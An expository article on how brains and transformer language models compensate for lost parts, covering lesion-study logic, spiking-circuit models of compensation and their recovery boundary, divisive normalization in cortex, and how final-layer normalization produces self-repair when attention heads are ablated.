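# Fast compensation in brains and self-repair in neural networks with frozen weights

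## What compensation is, and why it misleads lesion and ablation studies

Neuroscientists have long used lesion studies to find out what a part of the brain does. They destroy a region in an animal, or examine a patient who has lost one to a stroke or injury, and test the behaviour that remains. If they find a deficit, they infer that the region had a role in the behaviour. Researchers who study artificial neural networks reason the same way when they ablate a component. They replace its output with zero, an average, or its output on another input, and check how much worse the network does. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling et al., 2023) treats lesions and ablations as the same kind of intervention.

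According to *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region*, lesions were long the gold standard for showing that a region is necessary for a function. The best-known way neuropsychologists strengthen this inference is the double dissociation, in which damage to one area impairs function A and spares function B, while damage to another area does the reverse. Bell and Bultitude (2018), in *Methods matter*, describe this pattern as especially good grounds for a causal link.

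The results of a lesion or ablation are harder to interpret when the deficit is small or absent. Suppose a town has two bridges and closes one, and traffic over the river hardly slows. Perhaps nobody used the closed bridge, or perhaps half the town did and those drivers switched to the other one. The same number of cars crosses the river in both cases, so to tell them apart, someone has to count the cars on the open bridge before and after the closure.

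Compensation occurs when the surviving parts of a system make up some of what a lost part contributed. *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* gives two possible explanations for an animal's recovery from a lesion. Either the damaged area was never directly involved, or another area covered for it. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ask whether a component is "irrelevant or important yet compensated for" when the network fully makes up for its loss. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, still give compensation as a reason why ablation can understate a component's importance.

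Seghier and Price (2023), in *Interpreting and validating complexity and causality in lesion-symptom prognoses*, ask whether a region should be called "necessary" if damage to it causes symptoms only until the surviving circuitry adapts. They choose "critical" instead, meaning that damage there will affect processing and may produce symptoms at some point. They also list reasons why a study of many patients can miss a region that matters: more than one region may serve the function, people may differ in which regions they rely on, and symptoms fade. Neuroscientists call it degeneracy when different sets of regions can support the same ability.

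A large deficit can also mislead, because losing one region may disturb another that depended on its input. The lost region can then seem more important than it was, whereas compensation makes a part seem less important.

### Neurons and transformer components

Neurons signal to one another with brief electrical pulses. At a synapse, the junction between two neurons, a pulse from the sending neuron makes the receiving neuron either more likely to fire (excitation) or less likely (inhibition). A stronger synapse has a larger effect. Many neurons get excitatory input that doesn't affect their firing, because inhibition keeps them below the threshold for a pulse. Removing some of the inhibition can produce a response to that input immediately, even though no synapse has changed. Physiologists call this unmasking. Brain areas also commonly send connections back to the areas that feed them, so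 a disturbance in one place can travel in loops.

Most large language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. A transformer takes in text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next token. These scores are called logits, and a standard formula turns them into probabilities. One run from text to logits is called a forward pass. Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so researchers usually shift the logits to an average of zero before measuring anything.

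Inside the network, each token's position has a long vector of numbers to which every layer adds something. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, write out the step as an equation that comes to this in words:

stream after the layer = stream before the layer + attention output + MLP output

The running sum is called the residual stream. Several parallel attention heads produce the attention output. Each head brings information from earlier positions in the text to the current one, and the content of the text determines which positions count most. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network that works on one position at a time; its units are also called neurons. After the last layer, the network divides the stream by a measure of the stream's size, an operation called layer normalization (RMSNorm is a simpler variant), and multiplies the result by a fixed matrix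 to get the logits. Training sets the numbers in the heads, the MLPs and the matrix, which are called weights. In an ablation experiment, the researcher changes an output during the run but keeps all the weights frozen.

### Direct effect, total effect and self-repair

Because the residual stream is a sum, a token's logit is very nearly a sum too. If the divisor in the final normalization is held fixed, each component adds a separate amount to the logit, called its direct effect. The direct effect measures how far the component's output points in the direction that raises the logit of the token in question, usually the correct next one. A head with a direct effect of 0.5 raises the correct token's logit by 0.5 through its own output, apart from any effect it has through other components.

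To get the total effect, the researcher ablates the component, lets everything after it compute on the altered stream, and takes the change in the logit. (Signs vary between papers. McGrath and colleagues formally define both effects as changes from the normal output to the ablated one, so a helpful component has a negative direct effect in their definition. Here a positive direct effect means that the component helps, and a negative total effect means that its ablation hurts.)

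If no later part of the network made any use of a head's output, ablating the head would lower the logit by exactly the direct effect that the head had lost. Often the logit falls by less. Rushing and Nanda take the gap as their measure:

self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

In their example, the head has a direct effect of 0.5. They replace its output with the output it gives on an unrelated text, which brings its direct effect to roughly zero, a change of −0.5, but the logit falls by only 0.2. Self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so the components after the head have made up about three fifths of the loss. The figure is approximate because the substituted output may itself slightly raise or lower the correct token's logit.

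The same head could give other results. If the logit had risen by 0.1, self-repair would be 0.6, more than the head originally contributed. If it had fallen by 0.8, the formula would give −0.3. Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage rather than self-repair, because later components do worse without the head's output. Some heads have a negative direct effect, meaning they lower the correct token's logit. For these heads, a negative value is expected if later components offset the removal.

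The measure is a net figure, equal to the compensation minus what the logit loses because later components no longer receive the head's information. Suppose our head adds 0.5 to the logit directly and another 0.4 through information it supplies to later components. Without compensation, ablating it would lower the logit by 0.9. If other components make up 0.3, the logit falls by 0.6, and the formula returns −0.6 + 0.5 = −0.1, even though compensation has occurred. The measure therefore suits heads near the end of a network, which supply information to few later components. It is a poor guide to heads near the beginning, where a head may add almost nothing to the logit directly and still be indispensable to later components.

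McGrath and colleagues point out that someone who studies a neural network knows its complete causal structure and can read every variable in it. Neuroscientists cannot silence one region of a brain while holding every other neuron at its usual activity, so they cannot measure a direct effect. Their evidence of compensation has to come from the neurons they happen to record, or from how a deficit changes over time.

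### What can change after a loss

After a lesion or ablation, the surviving parts can change their activity, their gain, or the connections between them, and the whole system can change its strategy for doing the task.

Activity changes fastest. A neuron that loses an inhibitory input may fire more within milliseconds because its inputs now add up differently. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* describes how a disturbance may engage further areas both "in real-time and over time", and the real-time part needs no new wiring. Freezing a network's weights does not restrict changes in activity, because the weights fix only how a head's output depends on its input. Given a different residual stream, the head produces a different output.

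Gain is how strongly a neuron responds to a given input. When gain rises, all the neuron's responses grow in proportion, and its preferences among inputs stay the same. In the brain, gain can change nearly as fast as activity does, for instance where the pooled firing of a group of neurons divides the response of each one. Synapses also weaken or strengthen briefly. Zenke and Gerstner (2017), in *Hebbian plasticity requires compensatory processes on multiple timescales*, say these changes decay over a few hundred milliseconds and think they probably serve gain control rather than memory. The weights of a frozen network have no such short-lived states, so gain can change only where the design recomputes it from current activity, as in layer normalization. If an ablation shrinks the residual stream, the divisor shrinks with it, and whatever is left in the stream has a larger effect.

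Changes in connections take longer. Hebbian plasticity, the strengthening of synapses between neurons that are active together, can begin within seconds to minutes and last for days or more, according to Zenke and Gerstner. Homeostatic plasticity, which brings a neuron's activity back towards its usual level, is slower; one form takes about a day in cultured cells and two to three days in a living animal, according to *Models of Metaplasticity*. For structural changes after a stroke, *Neural repair mechanisms after ischemic stroke* (Irisa and Shichita, 2025) reports altered dendritic spines (the small protrusions on which many synapses sit) near the damage within 24 hours. Within the first week, spines form and disappear faster than usual and axons begin to sprout. Dendrites lengthen over the following weeks.

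Frozen weights rule all of this out by definition. In a brain, Hebbian change starts so early that timing alone cannot show whether a response that appears some minutes after a loss is fast compensation, in which no synapse has changed, or already involves plasticity.

A change of strategy means getting the same result by a different method. *Simulating lesion-dependent functional recovery mechanisms* gives the example of reading regularly spelled words aloud. A reader can recognise such a word whole or work out its sounds from the letters, and a reader who loses whole-word recognition can fall back on the letters. A test that scored only the pronunciation of these words would detect little wrong. *Context-sensitive computational mechanistic explanation in cognitive neuroscience* raises the possibility that recovery in general can work this way, with the ability returning at the level of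 the whole organism but relying on a different underlying computation.

How long compensation takes depends on whether the animal must discover another way to do the task. *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation* distinguishes behavioural compensation over a few hundred trials from compensation across sessions on separate days, and cites earlier work on compensation within a single trial.

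Whether a frozen network can change strategy depends on what counts as a change. The network may contain two routes to the same answer within one forward pass, and an ablation may make the result depend less on one and more on the other. This change in activity amounts to a change of method. But the network cannot produce an answer, detect that it is wrong and try another method within the same pass. It has more room to do this when it generates a longer text, because it takes its own earlier tokens as input.

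In brain research, the choice of technique largely determines which of these changes have time to occur before testing. Bell and Bultitude report that light-based methods can switch neurons off for milliseconds, while an injected drug typically needs 10 to 20 minutes to take full effect and wears off after a few hours. They add that animals need days to weeks to recover from surgery or a toxin before testing, and that researchers usually see patients days, weeks or even years after the injury. *What can we learn from inactivation studies?* notes that impairments are in many cases worst soon after the loss. A very early test may therefore measure the system before much compensation has happened, while a late one may show only the impairment that remains after compensation.

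### Depth in place of time

In a forward pass, depth in the network takes the place of time, because the layers compute in order from first to last. If a researcher ablates a head in layer 10, the heads in layers 1 to 9 compute exactly what they did before, and so do the other heads in layer 10, which share the same input. Only later components can respond. The MLP of layer 10 can respond in transformers where it takes its input after the attention heads have added their outputs, but not in those where it works in parallel with them. Position in the text also limits which computations can respond, because information in these models moves only from earlier tokens to later ones.

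In a brain, loops between areas let a loss in one region alter the activity of the regions that feed it, and the altered activity can travel around the loop again. In a transformer, by contrast, each component computes once per position in the pass. No head or MLP comes after a head in the last layer of a parallel design, so only the final normalization could offset the loss of that head.

Even the word "respond" can be misleading for networks. When a brain region is silenced, the neurons around it pass from the state they were in while it was working to a new one. In the usual ablation experiment, the researcher runs the network twice on the same text, once intact and once with the component's output replaced, and compares the two runs. The later components in the ablated run have no record of the intact run, so their "change" is a difference between two separate computations with the same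 frozen weights.

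## Models of circuits that compensate with fixed connections

The extra firing that follows a loss of inhibition compensates only if it comes from suitable neurons and in roughly the right amount. It isn't obvious how a circuit could manage this without relearning. In *Optimal compensation for neuron loss*, Barrett, Denève and Machens (2016) present a mathematical model in which compensation is a by-product of ordinary signalling. The model's neurons continually correct errors in the signal they jointly carry, and when one dies, the others correct the resulting error in the same way.

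### From a loss function to a circuit

The model starts with a population of neurons that represents a signal, for example the position of the eye. A later brain area reads the signal out as a weighted sum of the neurons' firing rates:

readout = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …

Here r is a neuron's firing rate and w is its weight, the fixed amount by which one unit of its firing changes the readout. Each pulse, or spike, adds one unit to the rate, and the addition then decays. If a neuron dies, the later area could restore the sum by raising the weights of the surviving neurons. Barrett and colleagues study the other solution, in which the weights stay fixed and the surviving neurons' firing rates change.

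They measure how well the population is doing with a loss function:

loss = (signal − readout)² + β × (r₁² + r₂² + …)

The first term penalises error and the second penalises activity, with β setting the strength of the activity penalty. Because the rates are squared, this penalty is smaller when two neurons share the activity than when one produces all of it.

In this model a neuron fires only when its spike would lower the loss. A spike adds 1 to the neuron's rate and w to the readout, and comparing the loss with and without the spike gives a condition for firing:

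w × (signal − readout) − βr > (w² + β)/2

Barrett and colleagues treat the left side as the neuron's voltage and the right side as its threshold. The voltage then represents the part of the error that this neuron could correct, minus a penalty for its recent firing.

The voltage must change whenever another neuron's spike moves the readout, or it will no longer track the error. A spike from neuron k moves the readout by wₖ, so it must change the voltage of neuron i by −wᵢwₖ, which is the strength of the connection from k to i. The loss and the firing rule therefore determine the wiring. Neurons whose weights have the same sign inhibit each other, and neurons whose weights have opposite signs excite each other. If the population represents several signals at once, each neuron has one weight per signal, and the products are summed over the signals. Neurons with similar sets of weights then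 inhibit each other, and neurons whose products sum to zero have no connection.

The signal reaches the neurons as excitation, and the recurrent connections feed the readout back as inhibition. Since the readout follows the signal closely, excitation and inhibition nearly cancel in every neuron, and the small remainder is the error. Neuroscientists call this a tight balance. This inhibition subtracts from a neuron's input, unlike divisive normalization, which divides the neuron's response.

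### Two neurons, worked through

A constructed example shows how much compensation the loss function produces. Let the signal be 10, let two neurons each have a weight of 1, and let β be 0.1. The loss is lowest when each neuron fires at 4.76, which gives a readout of 9.52. If one neuron died and the other kept firing at the same rate, the readout would drop to 4.76. But with one neuron, the loss is lowest when it fires at 9.09, which gives a readout of 9.09.

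| Constructed example | Firing rates | Readout | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both neurons alive | 4.76 and 4.76 | 9.52 | 4.8 |
| One dead, survivor unchanged | 4.76 | 4.76 | 29.7 |
| One dead, survivor compensates | 9.09 | 9.09 | 9.1 |

The dead neuron used to add 4.76 directly to the readout, but the readout falls by only 0.43. By the formula for self-repair in transformers, the surviving neuron has made up 4.33, or about 91 per cent of the loss. It can't make up all of it because the remaining error at the minimum equals β times its firing rate, so a higher rate requires a larger error. If β were 1 instead of 0.1, the surviving neuron would make up only half of the loss.

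The same compensation can be seen in individual spikes. With these numbers, the threshold is 0.55, and a spike lowers the firing neuron's own voltage by 1.1 and its partner's by 1. The signal raises both voltages until one neuron reaches the threshold and fires, which lowers both, and the two neurons end up taking turns. After one of them dies, nothing lowers the survivor's voltage between its own spikes, so it reaches the threshold about twice as often. This happens without any change to the synapses between living neurons or any part of the circuit detecting the loss.

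Barrett and colleagues scale this up to a network of 80 excitatory and 20 inhibitory neurons. When they remove three quarters of the excitatory neurons, the inhibitory neurons receive less excitation and deliver less inhibition, so the remaining excitatory neurons fire faster until the readout matches the signal again. The readout still matches the signal when they then remove three quarters of the inhibitory neurons as well.

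They prove that the result holds for all networks built this way. Each connection depends only on the weights of the two neurons it joins, and each threshold depends only on the neuron's own weights. If a neuron is deleted, the remaining network is therefore exactly the one that the derivation would have produced for the remaining neurons alone, so it is already wired to perform as well as those neurons can.

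A circuit can therefore compensate with fixed connections, but this model relies on a loop in which every neuron repeatedly receives the effects of every other neuron's spikes as input. A transformer's forward pass has no such loop.

### The recovery boundary

Compensation has a limit even in this idealised circuit, because a firing rate cannot go below zero. Suppose some neurons have positive weights and push the readout up, while others have negative weights and push it down. Once all the neurons with negative weights are dead, the others cannot produce a negative readout at any firing rate. Barrett and colleagues call this point the recovery boundary.

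The demonstration uses 32 neurons that represent two signals, a sine and a cosine wave. With a quarter of the neurons removed, the readout still follows both signals. With half removed, including every neuron with a negative weight for the first signal, the readout fails whenever that signal is negative, while the readout of the second signal is largely unaffected. The balance of excitation and inhibition breaks down at the same moments. A neuron can cancel excess excitation by firing, but cancelling excess inhibition takes a spike from a neuron with opposite weights, and those neurons have been removed.

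The loss the network can tolerate depends on which neurons die. If they die at random, the example network can lose 70 to 80 per cent of them when the survivors can fire as fast as necessary, but only 40 to 50 per cent when firing is limited to 80 spikes per second. A lesion in a region where neighbouring neurons have similar preferences is worse than random loss, because it can remove all the neurons that prefer a particular direction.

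This makes it harder to infer a region's function from a deficit. Two lesions of the same size can have very different effects, and a lesion with no visible effect may still have used up most of the circuit's capacity to compensate. In the two-neuron example, the readout hardly falls when the first neuron dies, but it drops to zero when the second dies. Barrett and colleagues speculate that Alzheimer's disease and stroke produce symptoms when damage pushes a circuit across its recovery boundary, and that earlier silent damage brings the circuit closer to that boundary.

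### Comparison with recordings

The model's most testable predictions concern tuning curves, which plot a neuron's firing rate against some property of the stimulus. After some neurons die, the survivors should on average fire more in response to the stimuli that used to drive the dead neurons. Barrett and colleagues say that an observation that contradicted this would invalidate the theory. In a simulated population where each neuron has a preferred direction, the neurons with preferred directions closest to those of the dead neurons fire more, and their preferred directions shift towards those of the dead neurons.

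Intact networks compensate in a similar way all the time. When a stimulus drives a neuron's firing rate to zero, that neuron has in effect left the circuit. Other neurons take over its share, and their tuning curves bend at that point. Barrett and colleagues therefore treat the death of a neuron as an extreme case of the silencing that ordinary stimuli cause.

They compare the model with existing data from three systems. The first is the oculomotor integrator, a group of neurons in the hindbrain that holds the eyes at a given horizontal position. Neurons in each half of the integrator fire more as the eyes move toward that side. When drugs inactivated the left half in goldfish, the fish could still hold eye positions on the right but not on the left. This fits the recovery boundary, since the injection silenced all the neurons that pushed in one direction. However, the result is weak evidence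 for compensation, because a system whose halves worked independently would fail on the same side.

The second system detects wind direction in crickets and cockroaches with four neurons, whose preferred directions are evenly spaced. When experimenters killed one of the neurons, the firing of the others did not change significantly. The model gives the same result, because each neuron covers a direction that the others cannot. But four neurons that did not influence each other would also behave this way, so the case shows only that the theory is compatible with an absence of compensation.

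In a harder test, Barrett and colleagues simulate 288 visual cortex neurons that represent image patches of 12 by 12 pixels, with weights fitted to photographs of natural scenes. If they silence the neurons that prefer vertical edges and hold all other rates fixed, vertical lines in the image degrade, but the image recovers if the other rates can adjust. With so many dimensions, no remaining neuron is a near copy of a silenced one, so the compensation comes from small changes in many neurons across the population. Some of these neurons contributed little or nothing to the image before the loss, so their new responses resemble unmasking.

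In the 1990s, Crook, Eysel and colleagues silenced small sites in the visual cortex of cats with GABA, an inhibitory transmitter, and recorded from neurons nearby. Neurons that preferred a different direction from the silenced ones, including the opposite direction, fired more to the silenced neurons' preferred direction. Neurons with a similar preference sometimes fired more and sometimes less. The 288-neuron model, which was compared with these recordings, produces only increases, but a 500-neuron version also produces some decreases. Nobody knows what fraction of the neurons the GABA silenced. The model matches the recordings if it was between 50 and 75 per cent of the neurons with the relevant preference.

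That is reasonable agreement for a model with few adjustable parts, but it doesn't test how fast the change happens. The theory predicts compensation faster than the timescale of spiking. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that GABA acts slowly enough that some synaptic plasticity could have occurred, and in 2016 they knew of no experiment that had measured how fast firing rates change after silencing.

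A newer experiment more closely matches the neuron loss in the model. Noda, Kienle and colleagues (2025), in *Homeostasis of a representational map in the neocortex*, used a laser to kill 30 to 40 neurons that responded strongly to sounds in the auditory cortex of each mouse, about 3 per cent of those they imaged. They then measured how similar the remaining population's responses to 34 sounds were to each other. The pattern of similarities was disturbed at the first measurement, a day after the ablation, and returned to its baseline within three days. Killing a similar number of neurons that did not respond to sounds left the pattern largely stable, so general damage from the laser probably did not cause the disturbance.

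On a simple reading, the model predicts that a redundant circuit will absorb a 3 per cent loss immediately. Instead, the surviving neurons responded less reliably from one presentation to the next, and their strongest responses did not differ from baseline on the first day of imaging but did from the third day after the ablation onwards. The recovery came mainly from previously unresponsive neurons that gained responses over days, which points to plasticity. Noda and colleagues also saw a prolonged disturbance when they selectively killed inhibitory neurons, whereas in the model inhibitory neurons compensate for each other's loss just as well as excitatory ones do.

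The experiment does not refute the model. It includes no measurements from the first minutes, and Noda and colleagues compared patterns of activity, which may change even while a weighted readout of them stays accurate. The model requires individual neurons to change their responses. The experiment is evidence against the idea that fast compensation in this part of the cortex is complete, because something remained for the slower process to repair.

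### The bounding box

Calaim, Dehmelt and colleagues (2022) explain the same kind of network with a picture in *The geometry of robustness in spiking neural networks*. For two signals, the current values form a point on a plane, and the readout is a second point nearby. Each neuron's threshold is a line on the plane. When the readout crosses that line, the neuron fires and the readout jumps back. Together, the lines form a polygon around the signal, called the bounding box, which limits how far the readout can get from the signal.

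When a neuron dies, the box loses one side. If four neurons form a square, this leaves a wide gap through which the readout can drift. With 21 neurons the box is nearly a circle, and the lines of the neighbouring neurons close the gap almost completely. Calaim and colleagues simulated networks with up to 50 neurons per signal and found that accuracy barely changed above about 5, although neurons in the smaller networks fired faster and more regularly.

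The network recovers if the box stays closed, even without the restored balance of excitation and inhibition that Barrett and colleagues had used to explain compensation. Calaim and colleagues show that a network of five neurons representing two signals can lose one neuron and keep working although its excitation and inhibition do not balance. Tight balance appears only when many neurons share each side of the box.

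Having spare neurons is not enough for compensation either. If neurons respond to the same signals without influencing each other, the output shrinks in proportion to the number that die. Calaim and colleagues also trained a conventional recurrent network of 1,000 units to produce an oscillation, and its performance declined rapidly when they removed units. A trained network with fixed weights does not compensate by default, so whether a transformer does must be tested experimentally.

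Another result is that exciting neurons disturbs the readout more than inhibiting them. Inhibiting a few randomly chosen neurons moves their lines outwards, where other neurons' lines take over, and the readout hardly changes. Exciting a single neuron moves its line inwards and distorts the readout, no matter how many other neurons there are. As circumstantial support, Calaim and colleagues cite experiments in which animals detected currents injected into a few cortical neurons, and say they know of no comparable sensitivity to inhibition. If real circuits share this asymmetry, researchers who silence a few neurons will tend to underestimate those neurons' influence.

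### What the wiring has to be like

The model's compensation depends on its connections, and real neurons differ from the model's in several ways. For example, most real neurons either excite all their targets or inhibit all of them (Dale's law), whereas a neuron in the basic model can do both. The version with separate excitatory and inhibitory populations follows Dale's law by sending inhibition through inhibitory neurons, but this introduces some approximation in small networks.

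Delays are more troublesome because the derivation assumes that a spike reaches the other neurons instantly, while real spikes take a millisecond or more. In that time, a second neuron with similar weights may fire to correct an error that the first has already corrected. The readout then overshoots, neurons on the opposite side fire to bring it back, and activity can bounce between the two sides. Calaim and colleagues call this "ping-pong" and compare it to an epileptic seizure. Very redundant networks, which are best protected against neuron death, are also the most prone to it. Widening the box prevents it but makes the code less precise. Removing the strongest excitatory connections between opposite neurons works better, and with 20 or so signals the network then performs about as well with delays of one or two milliseconds as without them.

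Compensation depends most on neurons with similar weights inhibiting each other on balance. If they excited each other, the death of one would deprive the rest of excitation, and they would fire less just when more firing was needed. Similar neurons may excite each other in this way in parts of the cortex. Most cortical synapses are local and excitatory, as Peron, Pancholi and colleagues (2020) point out in *Recurrent interactions in local cortical circuits*, and neurons with similar preferences form subnetworks with more connections than average.

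These connections are anatomical, and their net effect could still be inhibitory if enough of the excitation goes to inhibitory neurons. *The logic of recurrent circuits in the primary visual cortex* reports a direct measurement of the net effect in mice. Stimulating a group of neurons with light suppressed all cells more than 30 micrometres away but activated closer cells with similar preferences. The long-range suppression is broadly what the model needs, though it affected cells regardless of their preferences, and the short-range activation is the opposite of what it needs. On this evidence, a small lesion might release distant neurons from inhibition while depriving the nearest similar ones of excitation.

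When one brain area loses input from another, the loss can outweigh any compensation. *Cortical circuitry mediating interareal touch signal amplification* describes recordings from a mouse's secondary touch cortex before and after a lesion to the patch of primary touch cortex that serves a single whisker. Responses to that whisker fell, while responses to a neighbouring whisker whose patch was intact did not change significantly. The model makes no prediction about this case because it assumes that the signal keeps arriving at full strength and that only neurons within the population die. A lesion that also removes part of the input changes the signal that the surviving neurons represent, so they may accurately represent the wrong value.

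It remains unclear how closely evolution and learning have approximated the required wiring in brains. Barrett and colleagues cite work in which simple rules for synaptic plasticity can learn it, so in their account plasticity may build the circuit beforehand even though it plays no part in compensating for neuron loss. Engineers can avoid this uncertainty by building the wiring themselves. *Efficient and robust control with spikes that constrain free energy* (2026) applies this framework to control problems and lists tolerance of neuron loss among its advantages.

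## Normalization in cortex and in transformers

Barrett and colleagues' circuit compensates only if its connections closely match the neurons' weights. Compensation by division needs much less precise wiring. If a circuit divides each neuron's response by the summed activity of a group, silencing some of the group makes the remaining responses grow. Transformers' normalization layers also divide, and researchers can calculate exactly how the divisor changes after an ablation.

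### Divisive normalization

*Normalization of cell responses in cat striate cortex* (Heeger, 1992) proposed this kind of division to explain some puzzling responses in the primary visual cortex. A neuron there that prefers vertical stripes fires more as their contrast rises, then levels off. If the stripes are tilted, it levels off at a similar contrast but a much lower firing rate, so it can't simply have reached its maximum rate. Horizontal stripes laid over the vertical ones also reduce its firing, even if it doesn't respond to horizontal stripes shown alone. Both effects make sense if higher contrast and extra stripes excite other neurons in the group and so increase the divisor.

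Carandini and Heeger (2012), in *Normalization as a canonical neural computation*, give the general equation, which in slightly different symbols is:

Rᵢ = Rmax × Dᵢⁿ / (cⁿ + D₁ⁿ + D₂ⁿ + …)

Dᵢ is the drive of neuron i, the input it would respond to without division. The sum runs over the group, called the normalization pool. The constant c determines how strong the pooled drive must be before the division has much effect. The exponent n is often about 2, and Rmax sets the overall scale. Carandini and Heeger find the same form in systems as different as the retina, the fly's sense of smell and the higher visual areas of monkeys.

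A constructed example shows how normalization can compensate for a loss. Let four neurons each have a drive of 10, let c be 10, and set n and Rmax to 1. Each neuron responds at 10/(10 + 40) = 0.20, for a total of 0.80. If an experimenter silences two of them and their drive drops out of the pool, the response of each remaining neuron rises to 10/(10 + 20) = 0.33, for a total of 0.67. The total would have been 0.40 if the remaining two had not changed, so they have made up two thirds of the loss.

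With n = 1, the survivors make up a share of the loss equal to their total drive divided by the sum of that drive and c. If c were 100 instead of 10, the two survivors would make up only a sixth of the loss. A circuit that normalizes this way should therefore compensate well when the stimulus is strong and poorly when it is faint.

Division restores the size of the total response but not the lost information. The responses of all the surviving neurons in the pool grow by the same factor, and their preferences stay the same. If the two silenced neurons were the only ones that preferred vertical stripes, the others carry no more information about vertical stripes than before. In Barrett and colleagues' model, by contrast, the neurons most similar to the lost ones change most, and their preferences shift. Recordings could in principle show which of these patterns occurs.

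### How neurons might divide, and how fast

The example assumes that silencing a neuron removes it from the pool, which depends on how the circuit performs the division. If the neurons' own output feeds back to form the divisor, silencing some of them reduces the divisor. If the division happens earlier, on the way into the cortex, silencing cortical neurons may leave the divisor unchanged, in which case the remaining neurons' responses won't change either.

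One candidate is shunting inhibition. Inhibitory neurons open channels in another neuron's membrane and current leaks out, which divides the voltage that a given excitatory input produces. But in the models in *Shunting Inhibition Does Not Have a Divisive Effect on Firing Rates* (Holt and Koch, 1997), it lowered the firing rate by a roughly fixed amount, which is subtraction. Another candidate is short-term depression, in which synapses that carry visual signals into the cortex weaken briefly with use. A strong stimulus would weaken them more, regardless of which cortical neurons were active.

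In *GABAA inhibition controls response gain in visual cortex*, Katzner, Busse and Carandini (2011) blocked the main fast type of inhibition around neurons in the visual cortex of cats. The neurons' firing rose by up to 300 per cent, yet overlaid stripes still suppressed them as much as before. So this kind of suppression, the classic sign of normalization, does not seem to need local inhibition of that type. Carandini and Heeger think it unlikely that one mechanism accounts for normalization in every system.

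The division is fast, whatever produces it. Smith, Bair and Movshon (2006) found in *Dynamics of suppression in macaque primary visual cortex* that suppression from an overlaid pattern begins at nearly the same time as the neuron's response. Normalization could therefore raise the activity of surviving neurons within milliseconds of a loss. But Katzner and colleagues' result gives reason to doubt that this happens after a lesion confined to the cortex, since the divisor may come largely from signals that the lesion leaves intact.

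### Layer normalization and RMSNorm

Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, sets out the two common formulas for transformers side by side. For the residual vector x at one token's position, they are:

LayerNorm(x) = (x − μ)/σ × γ + β

RMSNorm(x) = x/σ × γ

In layer normalization, μ is the average of the vector's entries and σ is their standard deviation. RMSNorm doesn't subtract the average, and it divides by the square root of the average squared entry. After the division, γ rescales each entry and β shifts it. Training adjusts both parameters. Researchers can fold μ, γ and β into the weights of neighbouring layers without changing what the network computes, leaving only the division. A transformer normalizes the copy of the stream that each attention layer or MLP takes as input, and normalizes the stream once more before computing the logits.

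| | Divisive normalization in cortex | Layer normalization and RMSNorm |
|---|---|---|
| Pool | A group of neurons, often with varied preferences | All entries of one token's residual vector |
| Weighting | Some neurons may count more than others | All entries count equally |
| Constant | Large enough to matter for weak stimuli | Tiny; it only prevents division by zero |
| Power | Drives raised to a power of about 2, then summed | Square root of the average square |
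| Dynamics | Takes milliseconds and may involve feedback | None; one exact calculation each time |

The constant makes the biggest practical difference. It is close to zero in a transformer, so halving every entry of the stream would not change the next component's input. The compensation for a uniform change in size is complete, as it would be in the four-neuron example if c were zero.

An ablation doesn't shrink the stream uniformly, however, and its effect on the divisor depends on the direction of the ablated output. Suppose the stream has a length of 100 and a head's output has a length of 10. If the output points the same way as the rest of the stream, replacing it with zero shortens the stream to 90, and the division scales up what remains by 11 per cent. If the output is at right angles to the rest, the length falls only to 99.5, and the rest is scaled up by half a per cent. If it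 points the opposite way, removing it lengthens the stream to 110, and the rest is scaled down.

In *Normalizing the Normalizers*, Ren, Liao and colleagues (2017) link the two literatures by treating layer normalization, divisive normalization and batch normalization (which uses a unit's activity across many training examples) as members of one family that differ in which activities enter the average and the divisor. They also added a brain-like constant to the divisor and a penalty on activity, and networks trained this way did better at classifying images, modelling language and sharpening low-resolution pictures. This supports the view that the methods are mathematically related, but the work is about training, so we can't infer from it whether a cortex and a transformer respond alike when they lose a part.

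### How the final division offsets an ablation

Rushing and Nanda found that the division in the final normalization produces some self-repair, though they had expected nearly all of it to come from later heads and MLPs. They derive the amount for the simplest case, a head in the last layer of a parallel design, where only the final normalization can respond.

Let r be the final residual stream, S the divisor, and L the direction in the stream that raises the correct token's logit. Writing r·L for how far the stream extends in that direction, the logit is:

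logit = r·L / S

The ablation changes the head's output by ΔH and the divisor from S to S′:

new logit = (r + ΔH)·L / S′ = (S/S′) × (logit + ΔH·L / S)

The last term, ΔH·L / S, is the change in the head's direct effect, measured with the original divisor. Subtracting the original logit from both sides gives:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

The first term is the amplification of the existing logit, and the second is the head's lost direct effect, also slightly amplified. Take a logit of 15, a ratio S/S′ of 1.02 and a lost direct effect of 0.5. The first term is 0.02 × 15 = 0.30 and the second is 1.02 × (−0.5) = −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. A 2 per cent change in the divisor offsets 0.29, or 58 per cent, of the lost direct effect because it rescales the whole logit, and the head supplied only a small part of the logit.

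With these numbers, the logit would stay the same if the ratio were 1.034 and rise if it were higher. So ablating a head can seem to improve the network even though the head was helping.

Ignoring any constant added afterward, the division multiplies every token's logit by the same ratio. This can widen the gaps between logits, which raises the top token's probability, but it can't change the tokens' order. If losing the head gives a wrong token a higher logit than the right one, rescaling won't reverse that. Cortical normalization has the same limitation, since it makes the surviving neurons fire more without changing what they respond to.

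### How large the effect is

Rushing and Nanda measured the ratio for one head in Pythia-160M, a small open language model, over a million tokens of text. They kept the 2 per cent of tokens where the head's direct effect was highest. The ratio was above 1 on 90.66 per cent of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output on another text, on 98.75 per cent when they replaced it with an average, and on 100 per cent when they replaced it with zero.

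They picked this head because it shows the effect well, and they expect the selection of tokens to exaggerate it. When a head strongly supports the correct token, other components probably do too, so the head's output is more likely to point in the same direction as the residual stream. The type of ablation can also matter. For another head in the last layer of the same model, replacing the output with zero sometimes raised the correct logit even though the head's direct effect was positive. For one head in GPT-2 Small, however, all three ablations changed the divisor by similar amounts.

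To compare heads across several models, they added up the changes in the direct effects of all later heads and MLPs, and attributed the rest of the self-repair to the final normalization. By this measure, normalization restores around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average in many layers, again measured on the top 2 per cent of tokens.

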